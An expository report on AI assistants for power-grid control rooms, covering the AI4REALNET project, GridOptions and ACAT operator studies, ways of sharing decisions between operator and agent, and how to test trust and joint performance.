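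The project studies electricity grids, railways and air traffic together because their operators face similar decisions. After a workshop with companies from all three sectors, Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025) found in *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* that operators choose from a very large number of actions, under time pressure and with uncertain forecasts, and often have to coordinate with others. However, *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) reports that the consequences of a decision differ between networks, and that rail and air traffic are the most alike. A design that works for train dispatchers may therefore fail in a grid control room.

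### The two power-grid use cases

CORDIS's *AI-based decision-making for critical systems operations*, the project's entry in the EU's research database, lists six use cases across the three networks, two of which concern the power grid.

In the first, an assistant recommends remedies for congestion in real time and keeps learning from the operator's feedback. Mussi and colleagues want it to relieve overloads, reduce emergency redispatch so that the grid can take more renewable energy, and lighten the operator's workload. It needs the current state of the grid, forecasts, maintenance schedules and market signals. It also needs information on which actions are available, since some switches cannot operate again until a waiting time has passed.

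Each remedy has a "last time to decide":

last time to decide = deadline − time the remedy needs to take effect

Suppose lightning strikes line A at 15:00 and protection equipment will disconnect the overloaded line B at 15:10. If the substation split takes one minute and redispatch takes six, the operator has until 15:09 to order the split but only until 15:04 to order redispatch. An operator who studies the split for five minutes and then rejects it no longer has time for redispatch. A recommender could help by showing the decision deadline beside each proposal.

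The second use case moves the assistant from simulation to real operation. According to Enlit World's trade press report *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source*, it has two parts, coping with real-world conditions and alerting the operator when data limitations prevent the agent from acting fully on its own.

In Grid2Op an agent observes the whole grid, but real measurements can be missing, late or wrong. The project's position paper, *AI for the operation of critical infrastructures* (Mussi, Losapio and colleagues, 2024), describes the mathematics of acting on incomplete information. The grid has a true state s, which the agent cannot see directly. After an action a leads to a new state s′, the agent receives an observation o with probability O(o | s′, a). For example, if a faulty sensor reports an open switch as closed, the agent may plan a split for a grid layout that does not exist.

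To alert the operator, the agent needs a measure of how uncertain its forecasts are. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, an official summary of the year to September 2025, lists conformal prediction among the project's methods. This method uses the size of past errors to put a margin around a new forecast. Suppose the agent has made 99 earlier forecasts of the load on line B. For a margin that covers the true value at least 90 per cent of the time, it takes the 90th smallest error, say 6 percentage points. If the new forecast is 96 per cent of the line's limit, the range runs from 90 to 102 per cent. Because this range includes an overload, the agent could pass the decision to the operator.

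The 90 per cent guarantee holds only if the new case arises under the same conditions as the recorded cases. It may fail in a storm unlike any in the records, when an operator would most want the warning.

### Three ways to share a decision

The project studies three arrangements between the operator and the agent: AI-assisted human control, human-AI co-learning, and autonomous AI under human supervision. The table applies them to the congestion case.

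| Arrangement | The agent sends | The operator can answer by | The agent can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted human control | the overload on line B and a set of possible remedies | choosing one or finding another, then carrying it out | which remedies operators choose, if the system records this |
| Human-AI co-learning | specific advice, such as splitting the southern substation | accepting, rejecting or modifying it | what the operator prefers, and in which situations |
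| Autonomous AI under human supervision | a report that it has split the substation, or that it cannot continue | changing its task or taking over | mainly from the results of its own actions |

In the first arrangement, the agent may do most of the work of gathering information and selecting options, but the operator carries out every action. Recommenders such as enliteAI's use this arrangement.

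Leyli-abadi and colleagues call the second arrangement joint decision-making. In its most advanced form, the operator and the agent both watch the grid, make decisions and act independently, so each must know what the other is doing. If the operator orders redispatch while the agent splits the substation, the system operator may pay for redispatch it no longer needs, or the combination may overload one of the weaker routes. For co-learning, Leyli-abadi and colleagues suggest that the agent only advise and the operator accept, reject or modify the advice.

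A modification tells the agent more than a rejection, because it shows what the operator would rather do. One of the project's methods for using such answers is inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from people's choices to the goals that would explain them. As a simple illustration, suppose an operator always chooses the remedy with the lowest value of

C + w × n

where C is the cost in euros, n is the number of substations changed, and w is the amount the operator would pay to avoid changing one. On the first day, the operator can split one substation for nothing or pay €6,000 for redispatch, and chooses redispatch. This implies that w is more than €6,000. On another day redispatch would cost €15,000 and the operator chooses the split, so w is less than €15,000. Further choices would narrow the range.

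The estimate is unreliable if the formula omits something that influenced the operator's choice. If the operator avoided the split on the first day because of an approaching thunderstorm, the agent will have treated a temporary concern as a lasting preference. Operators also work in shifts, and an agent that averages the preferences of a cautious operator and a bold one may suit neither. If the agent learns too high a value of w, it will stop proposing the cheap topology actions that operators already underuse.

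In the third arrangement, the agent offers simple functions that it carries out by itself, and the operator combines them to complete a task. One function might keep line B below its limit, while another restores the normal layout when the grid is calm. The operator should not normally need to check how these functions work. After a fault, however, the system must reduce automation and let the operator control individual actions.

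Operators who take over at that point would face the out-of-the-loop problem. A realistic test would therefore make a function fail without warning and measure how long operators take to regain control.

### What the 2025 framework adds

Leyli-abadi and colleagues' framework is a design for the whole system around these arrangements, including the operator, the agent, the interface and the people who check compliance with regulations. It is meant to improve the operator's understanding of the grid, the agent, the operator's own strengths and weaknesses, and how colleagues' decisions affect one another. The interface can support this in four ways.

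- **Transparency** makes the agent's advice understandable, for example by showing which lines a split would relieve and which it would load more heavily.
- **Exploration** lets operators investigate for themselves. They could enter their own remedy and compare it with the agent's.
- **Animation** prompts operators to think or contribute, for example by asking whether an unfamiliar split agrees with what they know about the substation.
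- **Mirroring** shows operators patterns in their own decisions. It might point out that an operator has chosen redispatch in nine of the last ten cases in which a split was available.

Both animation and mirroring take up the operator's attention. A question about an unfamiliar split could help the operator learn during a quiet hour, but could delay the decision if it came three minutes before the deadline. Mirroring would also require the system to keep records of individual operators' decisions, which they might regard as surveillance.

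The researchers applied the framework to GridOptions, a decision-support tool in TenneT's control room. They concluded that the tool offers only AI-assisted human control. They recommended letting operators insert their own remedies and estimating the tool's uncertainty and reliability. They also said that more advanced arrangements should wait until the current version has proved reliable, robust and explainable. The framework therefore sets out an order of development as well as a list of features, but it gives no threshold for deciding when a tool is ready for the next stage.

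Its idea of trust also differs from that of the 2021 competition, which borrowed a model of trust between people that included intimacy. Leyli-abadi and colleagues note the objection that a machine has no motives or moral obligations, and so cannot be trustworthy in the way a person can. They define trustworthy AI as AI that meets specific ethical requirements. Engineers can test these requirements more easily than intimacy, but an operator may still not trust an agent that meets all of them.

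To assess risk, the framework adapts a method from disaster management that separates hazard, exposure and vulnerability. If the hazard is a harmful split, better training could make the agent less likely to propose one. Limiting the agent to a few substations would reduce exposure. Having operators practise reversing a split would make the grid less vulnerable to the agent's errors. The method is useful because it leads designers to consider remedies outside the agent.

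### InteractiveAI

The project's interface, InteractiveAI, comes from an earlier French project, CAB (Cockpit and Bidirectional Assistant). The research institute IRT SystemX led CAB with RTE, the railway company SNCF, the telecoms company Orange and the aircraft manufacturer Dassault Aviation. IRT SystemX planned CAB as a 48-month project to build a virtual assistant that could learn from an expert and teach one.

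InteractiveAI is an open-source framework that each industry can adapt by adding its own displays and AI modules. IRT SystemX's *Revolutionizing the supervision and control of critical systems* (2025) reports four transfers of the technology by September 2025, including to RTE, Orange and enliteAI. These transfers do not mean that operators in those companies were using it in daily work.

Bessa's presentation shows four main elements of the interface: a live view of the grid, a timeline of past events, notifications about risks, and agent suggestions that an operator can adopt. In the congestion case, the operator might see line B turn red on the map, check the timeline to see when A went out, and open the proposed split from the notification. The interface follows the hypervision idea that Marot and colleagues proposed in 2020.

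InteractiveAI connects to the simulator and the agents, so researchers can also use the operators' interface to run trials with people. They can compare different agents or displays by changing one and keeping the other fixed.

### AINETUS, the open-source package

AINETUS combines the project's power-grid software with InteractiveAI and Grid2Op. LF Energy, a foundation for open-source energy software, hosts it. According to LF Energy's *AINETUS*, the current version focuses on managing congestion through topology actions and redispatch, while voltage control, grid stability analysis and better alarm management are planned for later.

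The first of the package's three main parts is a collection of reinforcement learning agents. One approach, distributed learning, groups closely related measurements and actions so that several smaller agents can each learn part of the task. This needs less data and computing power than training one agent for the whole grid. But no division of the grid is exact, so the agents still have to coordinate.

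The second part, which Bessa calls alarm functions, predicts when an agent will fail, estimates uncertainty and displays explanations. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation* lists the study by Lehna and colleagues on learning to predict failures from data among the project's publications.

The third part is a fast power-flow solver based on a graph neural network, a type of network that represents the grid as points joined by lines. It predicts the flow on each line from the power entering and leaving the substations. Training penalises predictions that break the conservation of power. For a single substation i, ignoring losses, the error is:

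error = pᵢ − Σⱼ fᵢⱼ

Here pᵢ is the power that generators feed in at substation i minus the power that customers take out, and fᵢⱼ is the flow from substation i to its neighbour j. If wind farms feed 850 megawatts into a substation with only two lines, and the solver predicts flows of 400 megawatts on one and 440 on the other, the error is 10 megawatts. Training reduces such errors, so the solver does not need correct answers to learn from.

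However, conservation alone cannot give the right flows. A prediction of 300 megawatts on line A and 550 on line B also adds up to 850, so the solver must account for the lines' electrical properties too. It is useful because it is fast and could narrow down thousands of layouts in the few minutes an operator has. It would be sensible to check the final few with a conventional solver, because a small error matters when a split leaves line B just under its limit.

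In early 2026, Bessa reported that the partners had developed and tested the components within the project. They planned to integrate them in April on a virtual machine at RTE, and to publish releases in March and September 2026 and March 2027. Enlit World has since reported that AINETUS is available to users worldwide. LF Energy lists it as a "Sandbox" project, the foundation's entry stage, and is still preparing a detailed public roadmap. Neither source mentions the integration at RTE or a dated release, so it is unclear whether these steps happened on schedule. Integration on a virtual machine would test whether the software components work together, which is far short of a trial in the control room.

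### The evaluation protocol

Deliverable 4.1 (D4.1) sets out how the project will test its agents. It contains 62 indicators and 12 scenarios, according to CORDIS's report. These cover technical performance and scalability, robustness and safety, and the balance between human and AI. AI4REALNET's *Evaluation and test protocols* says all results will come from two validation campaigns.

The protocol goes further than the competitions. Its "perturbation agents" simulate cyberattacks as well as equipment failures, whereas the competition's opponent only disconnected lines. It also includes procedures for measuring workload, trust and user experience through InteractiveAI.

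CORDIS's report lists the main qualities to be measured but gives no formulas. The table below gives the usual meaning of five of these qualities, with invented measurements for the congestion case.

| Quality | Usual meaning | Possible measurement | Needs human participants? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | performance holds up under disturbance | share of runs completed with false readings, divided by the share without them | no |
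| Resilience | performance recovers after a disturbance | minutes until line B is back within its limit | no |
| Workload | the effort a task demands of the operator | the operator's own rating, and the time needed to choose a remedy | yes |
| Trust | willingness to rely on the agent | the operator's own rating, compared with how often they accept good and bad advice | yes |
| Co-learning | the operator and the agent improve by working together | change in the pair's results over several sessions | yes |

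Robustness is how much of its performance an agent keeps when some readings are false, while resilience is how quickly it recovers. If an agent completes 80 of 100 runs under normal conditions and 60 when some readings are false, its robustness on the measure in the table is 60/80, or 0.75. A second agent with the same score may take 40 minutes to clear an overload after a false reading, while the first takes 10. The first is more resilient, which matters because protection equipment may disconnect line B long before 40 minutes have passed.

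Simulations without an operator can measure both qualities, but only for the agent. An operator might notice a false reading that deceives the agent, or might believe the agent and ignore a correct reading. Testing how robust the two are together would require running the perturbation tests with human operators.

The three human measures are also hard to interpret. An operator's workload can fall because the operator has stopped checking the agent's advice, so a lower rating is an improvement only if decisions stay at least as accurate. Likewise, a higher trust rating is an improvement only if operators still reject bad advice. Measuring co-learning requires repeated sessions and a comparison group. Operators usually improve with practice on any new exercise, and without a comparison group researchers could mistake that improvement for a benefit of working with the agent.

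By September 2025 the project had specified much more about how operators and agents work together than it had measured. CORDIS's report gives no result for any of the 62 indicators. It does state that one agent, trained by imitation with "soft labels", outperformed deep reinforcement learning agents. With soft labels, the agent learned to rank several good actions instead of copying a single best one, which could suit a recommender that has to offer alternatives. The report also states that the agent ensures explainability and safety, but a better score in simulation cannot establish either. The project's publications also include a user-experience study of a congestion tool.

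### Other European assistants

The German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB-AST has developed GridCompanion, an assistant it presented in Leipzig in April 2026. VDE (2026), the German association for electrical engineering, says it simplifies analyses for control room staff without exposing sensitive data or intervening in the grid. GridCompanion therefore fits AI4REALNET's first arrangement, in which the operator carries out every action.

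*Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025), a Delft University of Technology master's project at TenneT, examines how GridOptions could move from one-way advice to joint decisions. Koster observed work in the control room and designed new displays, including one that shows how uncertainty changes over time. Koster argues that hypervision describes what an interface should do but not how the operator and the AI should interact, and that the vision is not yet based on existing work practices.

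In his design, how the operator and the agent interact depends on how much time there is. In the congestion case, an operator planning the next day could enter an alternative to the agent's split, compare the two and explain a preference. Once line B is overloaded, the operator may only have time to accept or reject the split, and would have to wait until the grid is safe to explain why.

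## Studies with operators

Only two published studies appear to have measured how people use an AI assistant for grid control. Eight operators took part in one and a single expert in the other. In a third project, researchers watched operators at work so they could design a better assistant.

### GridOptions and its eight users

In *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) tested GridOptions with all eight senior operators at TenneT who use it. The tool offers several strategies for preventing congestion up to 24 hours ahead, with evidence for and against each.

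The researchers met the operators one at a time in the control room. All eight filled in a questionnaire on trust and acceptance, then worked through 11 small tasks. For each task, the researchers noted whether the operator finished it alone, finished it with help or failed. Three operators returned for another session, two because they had done very well and one because they had done less well. These three carried out broader tasks in their own way while the researchers recorded them, then rated the tool's usability and their workload.

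| Measure | Score (0–100) | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 90 | 8 |
| Trust | 69.2 | 8 |
| Usability | 91.7 | 3 |
| Workload | 0 | 3 |
| Match with the designers' expected steps | 100 | 3 |
| Consistency between operators | 99.3 | 3 |

No operator failed a task. Four needed no help, two asked only about the substation drawings, and two asked for help more often. The tasks tested whether operators could navigate the tool, not whether they chose a good strategy.

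The last two measures in the table are new. They come from the Joint Control Framework, a method that places each step of a task on a timeline and records whether the person is perceiving, deciding or acting. It also assigns each step to one of six levels of thinking, from the physical state of a switch to the operator's understanding of the whole situation. For GridOptions, the method produced a sequence of 20 steps. The operator decides to study the next day, chooses the data, finds the congested hours and checks which lines are overloaded. The operator then adds the tool's strategies to the table, picks the best one, checks its effect on the same lines and opens a drawing of the substation to see which switches to operate.

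All three operators followed this sequence, except that they sometimes skipped the drawing because they already knew the switching actions. Viebahn and colleagues calculate both scores as 100 minus a standard deviation, but don't explain how they turn a sequence of steps into numbers. The method could reveal a confusing screen, but an operator who followed every expected step and then picked a poor strategy would still score 100. GridOptions also leaves little room to depart from the sequence, because once the operator has chosen the data, every other action only changes the display.

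For usability the researchers used the System Usability Scale, ten statements that people rate from 1 to 5. Five are positive and five negative, and the standard formula is:

score = 2.5 × [Σ(p − 1) + Σ(5 − n)]

Here p stands for the ratings of the positive statements and n for those of the negative ones. The operators' main reservation was about the statement that the tool was well integrated, which they rated 3 or 4. A 3 lowers the score by 5 points and a 4 by 2.5, so this statement accounts for 40 to 50 per cent of the points missing from a perfect score.

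The workload score comes from the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and the person's own performance. The score of zero is weak evidence of the tool's effect on workload, because the operators were studying congestion in advance, with no line overloaded and no deadline, and nobody did the same work without the tool for comparison. Viebahn and colleagues offer their results as a baseline for later versions, but no later version can score below zero for workload, so this measure cannot show an improvement.

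The operators knew little about AI tools and were neutral about relying on them. They were positive about what AI could do for their work but disagreed about how much transparency they needed. The questionnaire covered both AI decision support in general and willingness to use the tool every day. The researchers acknowledge that none of the test cases included a poor recommendation. The study therefore cannot show whether a trust score of 69.2 is too high or too low, because that depends on how often the tool is wrong and whether its users notice.

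### Seven scenarios with and without a recommender

An earlier American experiment did compare work with and without an AI tool. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (2022) describes this pilot at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, where one expert solved seven scenarios in a replica control room. In each scenario, a simulated 118-bus grid lost a line or transformer. The expert worked through all seven both with an operations manual alone and with the manual plus ACAT, an early prototype that uses a neural network to recommend a series of actions. He could ignore its advice.

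The researchers measured how long he took, how much he changed the grid and how far the grid remained outside its limits afterwards. The table shows his first attempt without ACAT and his attempt with it. Lower values are better for every measure. The times are presumably in seconds.

| Scenario | Time: without / with ACAT | Changes to the grid: without / with | Remaining violations: without / with |
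|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easy) | 591 / 0 | 2 / 1 | 112.7 / 8.4 |
| 2 (easy) | 462 / 103 | 77 / 296 | 0 / 0 |
| 3 (easy) | 417 / 630 | 568 / 491 | 0 / 0 |
| 4 (medium) | 468 / 918 | 369 / 182 | 0 / 0 |
| 5 (medium) | 605 / 721 | 448 / 592 | 0 / 0 |
| 6 (medium) | 289 / 148 | 203 / 370 | 45.6 / 79.0 |
| 7 (hard) | 560 / 746 | 565 / 876 | 0.9 / 0 |

He was slower with ACAT in four of the seven scenarios. However, he met scenarios 3, 5 and 7 with ACAT first, so he may have been slower only because they were new to him. He recorded a time of zero in scenario 1 because he had solved it before and entered the answer from memory. The two remaining informative cases conflict. He took almost twice as long with ACAT in scenario 4, which he had already seen, but was faster with it in scenario 6, which was new to him. The researchers found no statistically significant effect of ACAT on time.

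ACAT performed best in Scenario 4. Using it, the participant resolved the problem with half as much change to the grid, and with about a third less change than when he repeated the scenario without it. But he spent longer checking the recommendation, and still rated his trust in ACAT below his trust in the manual.

In scenario 6, the operator worked out a complete solution on the study screen with ACAT available. He then left out one of the actions on the console representing the real grid because he was confident that the grid did not need it, and violations remained. He still gave his performance the highest possible rating in this and every other scenario. A trial that relied on operators' self-ratings would have missed the error.

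In five of the scenarios, the participant's average trust in ACAT was between 1.7 and 2.3 out of 5, about a point below his trust in the manual. He explained some of the reasons in interviews. ACAT identified places by number, while operators know substations by name. It often recommended disconnecting customers, which he never found necessary, and never suggested switching a line or starting an idle power station. He also had too little experience with it to know how reliable it was. He avoided using it in many of the scenarios where it was available, so some of the results "with ACAT" partly reflect him working alone.

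The two measures of workload did not always agree. The participant wore a chest strap that recorded variation in the time between his heartbeats, which tends to fall as mental effort rises. The heartbeat data suggested more effort with ACAT in scenarios 2, 5 and 7, while his questionnaire answers showed little difference overall. In scenario 4 the heartbeat data suggested slightly more effort without ACAT, but he rated the work as more demanding with it. One person's results cannot show which measure is better, but they are a reason to use both in a larger trial.

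### Operators during a real overload

For his Delft thesis, Koster watched eight TenneT operators over the last four hours of one shift and the first four of the next, and spoke with two senior and two regular operators. He asked them to explain their thinking when the work allowed it. He could not take photographs for security reasons, so he relied mainly on handwritten notes and sketches.

One overload that he followed from beginning to end went roughly like this:

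1. The load on a line reached 110 per cent. The senior operator began to prepare a backup plan and checked the forecast, which showed no congestion there.
2. At 120 per cent he decided to act. He simulated two ways of rerouting the power, and neither solved the problem.
3. Redispatch would take too long and forcing a plant to shut down seemed too risky. He simulated isolating a section of the grid, which would relieve the line but break the N-1 rule.
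4. He accepted that risk for a short time and had a colleague carry out the switching.
5. He then ordered redispatch from two producers to remove the surplus of 50 megawatts.
6. While waiting, he looked for the cause. A plant that had declared an output of zero was producing 70 megawatts.

In this case, GridOptions would have given the operator no useful recommendation to accept or reject, because it depends on data from forecasting software that ran only every one to three hours and had missed the overload. Its users' high ratings could not reveal this limit. Koster also found that operators routinely check forecasts against market prices, the weather and live measurements, and compare GridOptions' proposals with their own judgement. A careful user would treat such a tool this way, but Koster did not count how often it changed a decision.

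The observation also helps explain the operators' reservation about integration. Each operator had six screens, and they all shared a video wall. They had to combine information from separate programs for live data, forecasts, market bids, maintenance and the weather. In an emergency, they sometimes watched only the bar charts of line loads.

### Three ways of working together

In *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026) turned these observations into three patterns of interaction. The patterns depend on the time available and on the forecasts, because forecasts for the next day may differ on where congestion will occur.

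| | Real time | Later the same day | Next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator | limits the search to one region and a few minutes | fixes part of a plan and asks the AI to build on it | compares forecasts and chooses which to study |
| The AI | finds remedies quickly | adds further actions and watches whether the plan still works | finds remedies for each forecast and tests them on the others |
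| The result | one plan, carried out at once | a series of actions to use as needed | plans for different kinds of weather |

In the congestion case, suppose lightning strikes line A at 15:00 and the operator has until 15:09 to order the substation split. The operator might spend two minutes understanding the problem, then ask the AI to search only the substations around the city. If the search takes the full five minutes that Koster and colleagues allow, the result arrives at 15:07, leaving the operator two minutes to judge it. The time limit the operator sets for the search therefore matters as much as the region searched.

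When they have several hours, the operator and the AI can develop a plan in several rounds. If one substation layout appears in most of the good plans, the operator can settle on that layout and ask for a second action to deal with the remaining congestion. The AI then checks the combined plan against each new forecast and notifies the operator if it is no longer sufficient. When planning for the next day, the operator might ask for remedies for a windy forecast and a calm one, test each set on the other forecast, and wait before committing.

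No operators tested these patterns or the interface that supports them, because staff shortages made such tests too hard to arrange. Koster instead showed mock-ups to a control room researcher at TenneT and the lead engineer of the optimisation tool, in one-hour online sessions. Both liked being able to follow a plan's effect as forecasts change. The engineer questioned how much control the operator should have, arguing that a good optimiser should do the job alone once someone has set its limits. Settling that disagreement would take a trial in which some operators could steer the search and others could not.

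AI4REALNET funded both the evaluation of GridOptions and the work on these patterns. The project does not appear to have published results from its planned trials with operators.

### Trust, reliance and joint performance

Reported trust is how much operators say they trust a tool. Reliance is how much they act on its advice, and it is justified when they accept good advice and reject bad advice. Joint performance is how well the grid runs when the operator and the tool work together. Leyli-abadi and colleagues list "appropriate trust" among the things an assistant should support, but a questionnaire alone cannot show whether trust is appropriate.

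*Overtrust* leads people to rely on a tool when they should not, and *undertrust* leads them to reject help that would have worked. The participant in the ACAT experiment reported low trust, but it is unclear how much of this was undertrust. He was probably right to refuse to disconnect customers, but in scenario 4 he did better with the tool than without it, and his trust in it was no higher.

How often operators accept advice is also a poor measure by itself. Suppose an agent proposes the right remedy in 80 of 100 cases, and two operators each accept 80 of its proposals and give it the same trust rating. When either operator rejects a proposal, they find a working remedy of their own half the time.

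| | Operator X | Operator Y |
|---|---|---|
| Right proposals accepted | 76 of 80 | 64 of 80 |
| Wrong proposals accepted | 4 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Cases solved after rejecting a proposal | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Total cases solved | 86 | 74 |

X's judgement adds something to the agent, which would have solved 80 cases alone. Y would have done better by accepting everything. In general, the share of cases that the pair solves is:

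J = q[a + (1 − a)h] + (1 − q)(1 − b)h

Here q is the share of proposals that are right, a is the share of right proposals the operator accepts, b is the share of wrong ones the operator accepts, and h is the chance that the operator finds a working remedy after rejecting a proposal. This chance will often be lower than the operator's usual success rate, because checking the proposal has used up some of the time.

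Suppose that Y solves 70 cases without the agent. A study that compared only Y's results with and without the agent would report an improvement from 70 to 74, but it would not show that the agent alone would have solved 80.

### The three-way experiment

To separate these effects, researchers would need to run the same scenarios with an operator alone, an agent alone, and both together. Some of the agent's advice would have to be wrong, and the agent should act on that same wrong advice when it works alone, so that researchers can measure how many of its errors the operator prevents.

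The ACAT experiment showed that operators remember scenarios, so no operator should see the same one twice. Researchers could prepare two matched sets of ten. Half the operators would solve set A alone and set B with the agent, and the other half would do the reverse. For each case, the researchers would record the agent's proposal, whether the operator simulated it, the final decision and the time. They would also note whether the grid met the N-1 rule at the end. Operators would rate their trust and workload, and the researchers would compare these ratings with the operators' actions.

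The wrong advice needs as much thought as the scenarios. In the congestion case, one faulty proposal might split the substation in a way that overloads one of the weaker routes. A simulation would reveal the overload, so this proposal tests whether operators check. Another might look safe in every simulation but require a switch that the operator knows to be faulty, which tests whether operators use knowledge that the agent lacks. Testing a tool such as GridOptions, which offers several strategies, would require some lists in which the most attractive option is bad and a few in which every option is. These lists would test whether evidence for and against each option reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance, as Viebahn and colleagues expect.

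It is harder to choose how often the advice should be wrong. Operators who meet an error every few minutes will become more suspicious than they would be at work, but if errors are rare, there are few to study. If 24 operators each solve ten scenarios with the agent, an error rate of one in 20 produces only 12 wrong proposals. If operators accepted half of these, the estimated acceptance rate would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 28 percentage points. An error rate of one in five would produce 48 wrong proposals and reduce the margin to about 14 points. Both margins would be wider in practice, because decisions by the same person tend to be similar.

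GridOptions has only eight users, and a study with them would include just 16 wrong proposals if one in five were wrong. Getting more would probably require several system operators to take part, or the same people to return for many sessions. Students could increase the number of participants, but they lack the local knowledge that is a main reason for keeping an operator in charge.

Nobody appears to have run this experiment for a power grid. Viebahn and colleagues tested only operators with the tool. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* compares one person with and without a tool, but its experiment did not test the tool's recommendations alone or include deliberate errors. The competitions tested agents without operators.

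Some studies in other industries have had more participants. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) describes an experiment with 92 volunteers, in four groups of 23, in a simulated control room for a formaldehyde plant. The participants' average age was 25 and they had some training in chemical engineering. The groups received different levels of support, and only one had an AI system to help with decisions. This design can show whether AI support adds anything to better alarms and on-screen procedures. No group consisted of the AI alone, so the experiment can't measure whether a person improves on the AI's performance.

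### An examination for air traffic agents

Air traffic control has a more developed way of testing an agent alone. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) tested agents on exercises from the basic course for new controllers at NATS, which provides air traffic control in the UK. The five-month course follows the UK aviation regulator's requirements. The researchers rebuilt its simulator exercises, with about 30 for practice and a separate examination set that the agents did not see beforehand.

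In the examination, an agent controls traffic in three half-hour exercises while an instructor watches. The instructor grades each skill on a four-point scale and writes down the reasons. An assessor then reads the reports and decides whether each skill is satisfactory. The researchers tested Falcon, which searches for the best set of flight paths, and Hawk, which follows rules drawn from interviews with experts.

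| Agent and test date | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | fail | fail | fail | pass |
| Hawk, January 2025 | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| Hawk, August 2025 | fail | pass | pass | pass |

The written comments helped both the assessor and the developers. After an instructor noted that Hawk's plans seemed short-sighted, the developers changed it to detect conflicts earlier and position aircraft in advance, and its planning grade rose.

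Both agents failed on safety even though they kept the aircraft at least the minimum distance apart. Controllers must give instructions that would keep aircraft apart even if they gave no further instructions, regardless of the wind or how slowly a pilot responds. Grid operators must meet a similar standard under the N-1 rule. An agent that keeps every line within its limit but leaves the grid unable to withstand another loss can still earn a good competition score, but an instructor applying this standard would fail it.

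Human grading is useful only if different instructors reach similar conclusions. Carvell and colleagues had at least seven instructors grade each of 19 runs, some performed by trainees and others by agents. The instructors' agreement was 0.64, where 0 is no agreement and 1 is complete agreement, and they agreed about as much on agents as on trainees. This level of agreement is well above chance, but low enough that a single instructor's grade should not decide the result.

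The "human in the loop" in the paper's title is the instructor, and no controller worked with either agent. The researchers also left communication and human factors out of the examination for now, though these are the skills that matter most when a person and an agent share a task.

A system operator could adapt the method to cover all three parts of the experiment. TenneT trains its operators internally because no outside course covers the work, so its instructors would first have to agree on exercises and a marking scheme. They could then grade replays of an operator, an agent and the two together without knowing which they were watching. In the congestion case, they would mark whether the split relieved line B, whether the grid was secure again afterwards and how long that took. They would need a recording of the agent's proposals and the operator's answers to grade how well the two worked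 together. Different instructors would have to grade that part, because the recording would reveal who had done the work.

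## Tools and automatic controllers in working control rooms

Senior operators at TenneT already use a recommender for topology actions, and RTE has automatic controllers that curtail wind and solar farms without an operator's approval. Neither is a reinforcement learning agent. Many of the newer tools are still in trials, and some claims about them come only from the companies that sell them.

| Tool | Where | What it does | Status | Latest account |
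|---|---|---|---|---|
| GridOptions | TenneT, Netherlands | proposes topology actions | in use | 2026 |
| ToOp | 50Hertz, Germany, and Elia, Belgium | searches for topology actions | on trial in grid operation | 2026 |
| AI Genie | California ISO | reviews planned outages | in use, according to its vendor | 2026 |
| Qihang | State Grid Jiaxing, China | helps a dispatcher with faults | in use, according to China Daily | 2025 |
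| GridCompanion | unnamed grid companies | analyses grid data | first trials | 2026 |
| Pacific Northwest and Amazon tools | a simulated control room | support emergency decisions | evaluation announced | 2026 |
| NAZA | RTE, France | curtails wind and solar farms | in service | 2025 |
| Grid Mind | Jiangsu, China | sets generator voltages | prototype installed, according to its developers | 2020 |

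### How GridOptions finds its strategies

TenneT built GridOptions with Delft University of Technology and Artelys, the company that won the 2023 competition. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes the first version, which covers part of the Dutch 110-kilovolt grid with nine controllable substations. The tool supports the security check that operators make on the evening before each working day. It can therefore take about an hour to calculate, which would be far too long during an overload.

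The tool recommends strategies, each of which specifies the layout of the substations at every time step of the next day. It finds them in five stages:

1. It calculates the flows for every permitted layout at every time step, both with all equipment in service and after each possible loss. At most three substations may be split at once, and each busbar must keep at least two lines or transformers. The calculation uses the DC approximation, a simplified model that ignores voltage but is very fast.
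2. It keeps layouts that stay within the limits for a long time. The developers call this "Tetris selection", because it fits long blocks of time together until every step of the day has enough layouts to choose from.
3. It links the remaining layouts into sequences and finds the best ones for many different priorities.
4. It groups the sequences by the substations they use, then picks a few from each group.
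5. It checks this final selection with PowerFactory, the commercial program that TenneT's operators already rely on, which includes the voltages.

The third stage weighs five objectives. Two are low line loads, with and without a loss. The other three are few switching times, few split substations and small changes from one layout to the next. The cost of a strategy is:

cost = Σₜ Σₖ wₖ × cₖ(t)

Here cₖ(t) is the cost under objective k at time step t, and wₖ is the weight of that objective. The tool draws many sets of weights at random. For each set, it uses Dijkstra's algorithm, which route planners use to find the shortest path through a road network, to find the sequences with the lowest weighted cost.

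A simplified version of the congestion case shows why the weights matter. One strategy for tomorrow keeps the southern substation split all day, and line B would reach 97 per cent of its limit if line A went out. Another changes to a different split at noon, which would hold line B to 88 per cent. Suppose each percentage point of load adds a penalty of 1 and each change of layout adds 10, with a weight of w on load and 1 − w on layout changes. The total penalties are then 97w and 88w + 10(1 − w). The first strategy has the lower penalty when w is below about 0.53, and the second when w is above that. The tool keeps both strategies because which one is better depends on the weights.

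Random weights alone could still produce 20 variations on the same split, so the fourth stage groups strategies that use the same substations. From each group, the tool takes the best strategy under each objective, the best on average, and a few with the fewest switching times. There are usually four or five groups, which leaves 20 to 30 strategies for the day. Engineers call this quality-diversity optimisation because it looks for good solutions that differ from one another.

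### What the operator sees

Each strategy has a block of rows in the display, and each time step has a column. The rows show the highest line load with everything in service, the highest line load after the loss of any one element, the number of substations to change and the number that are split. Yellow and red mark loads above warning levels. The default strategy, with no substation split, is shown with the alternatives, and operators prefer it whenever it is feasible.

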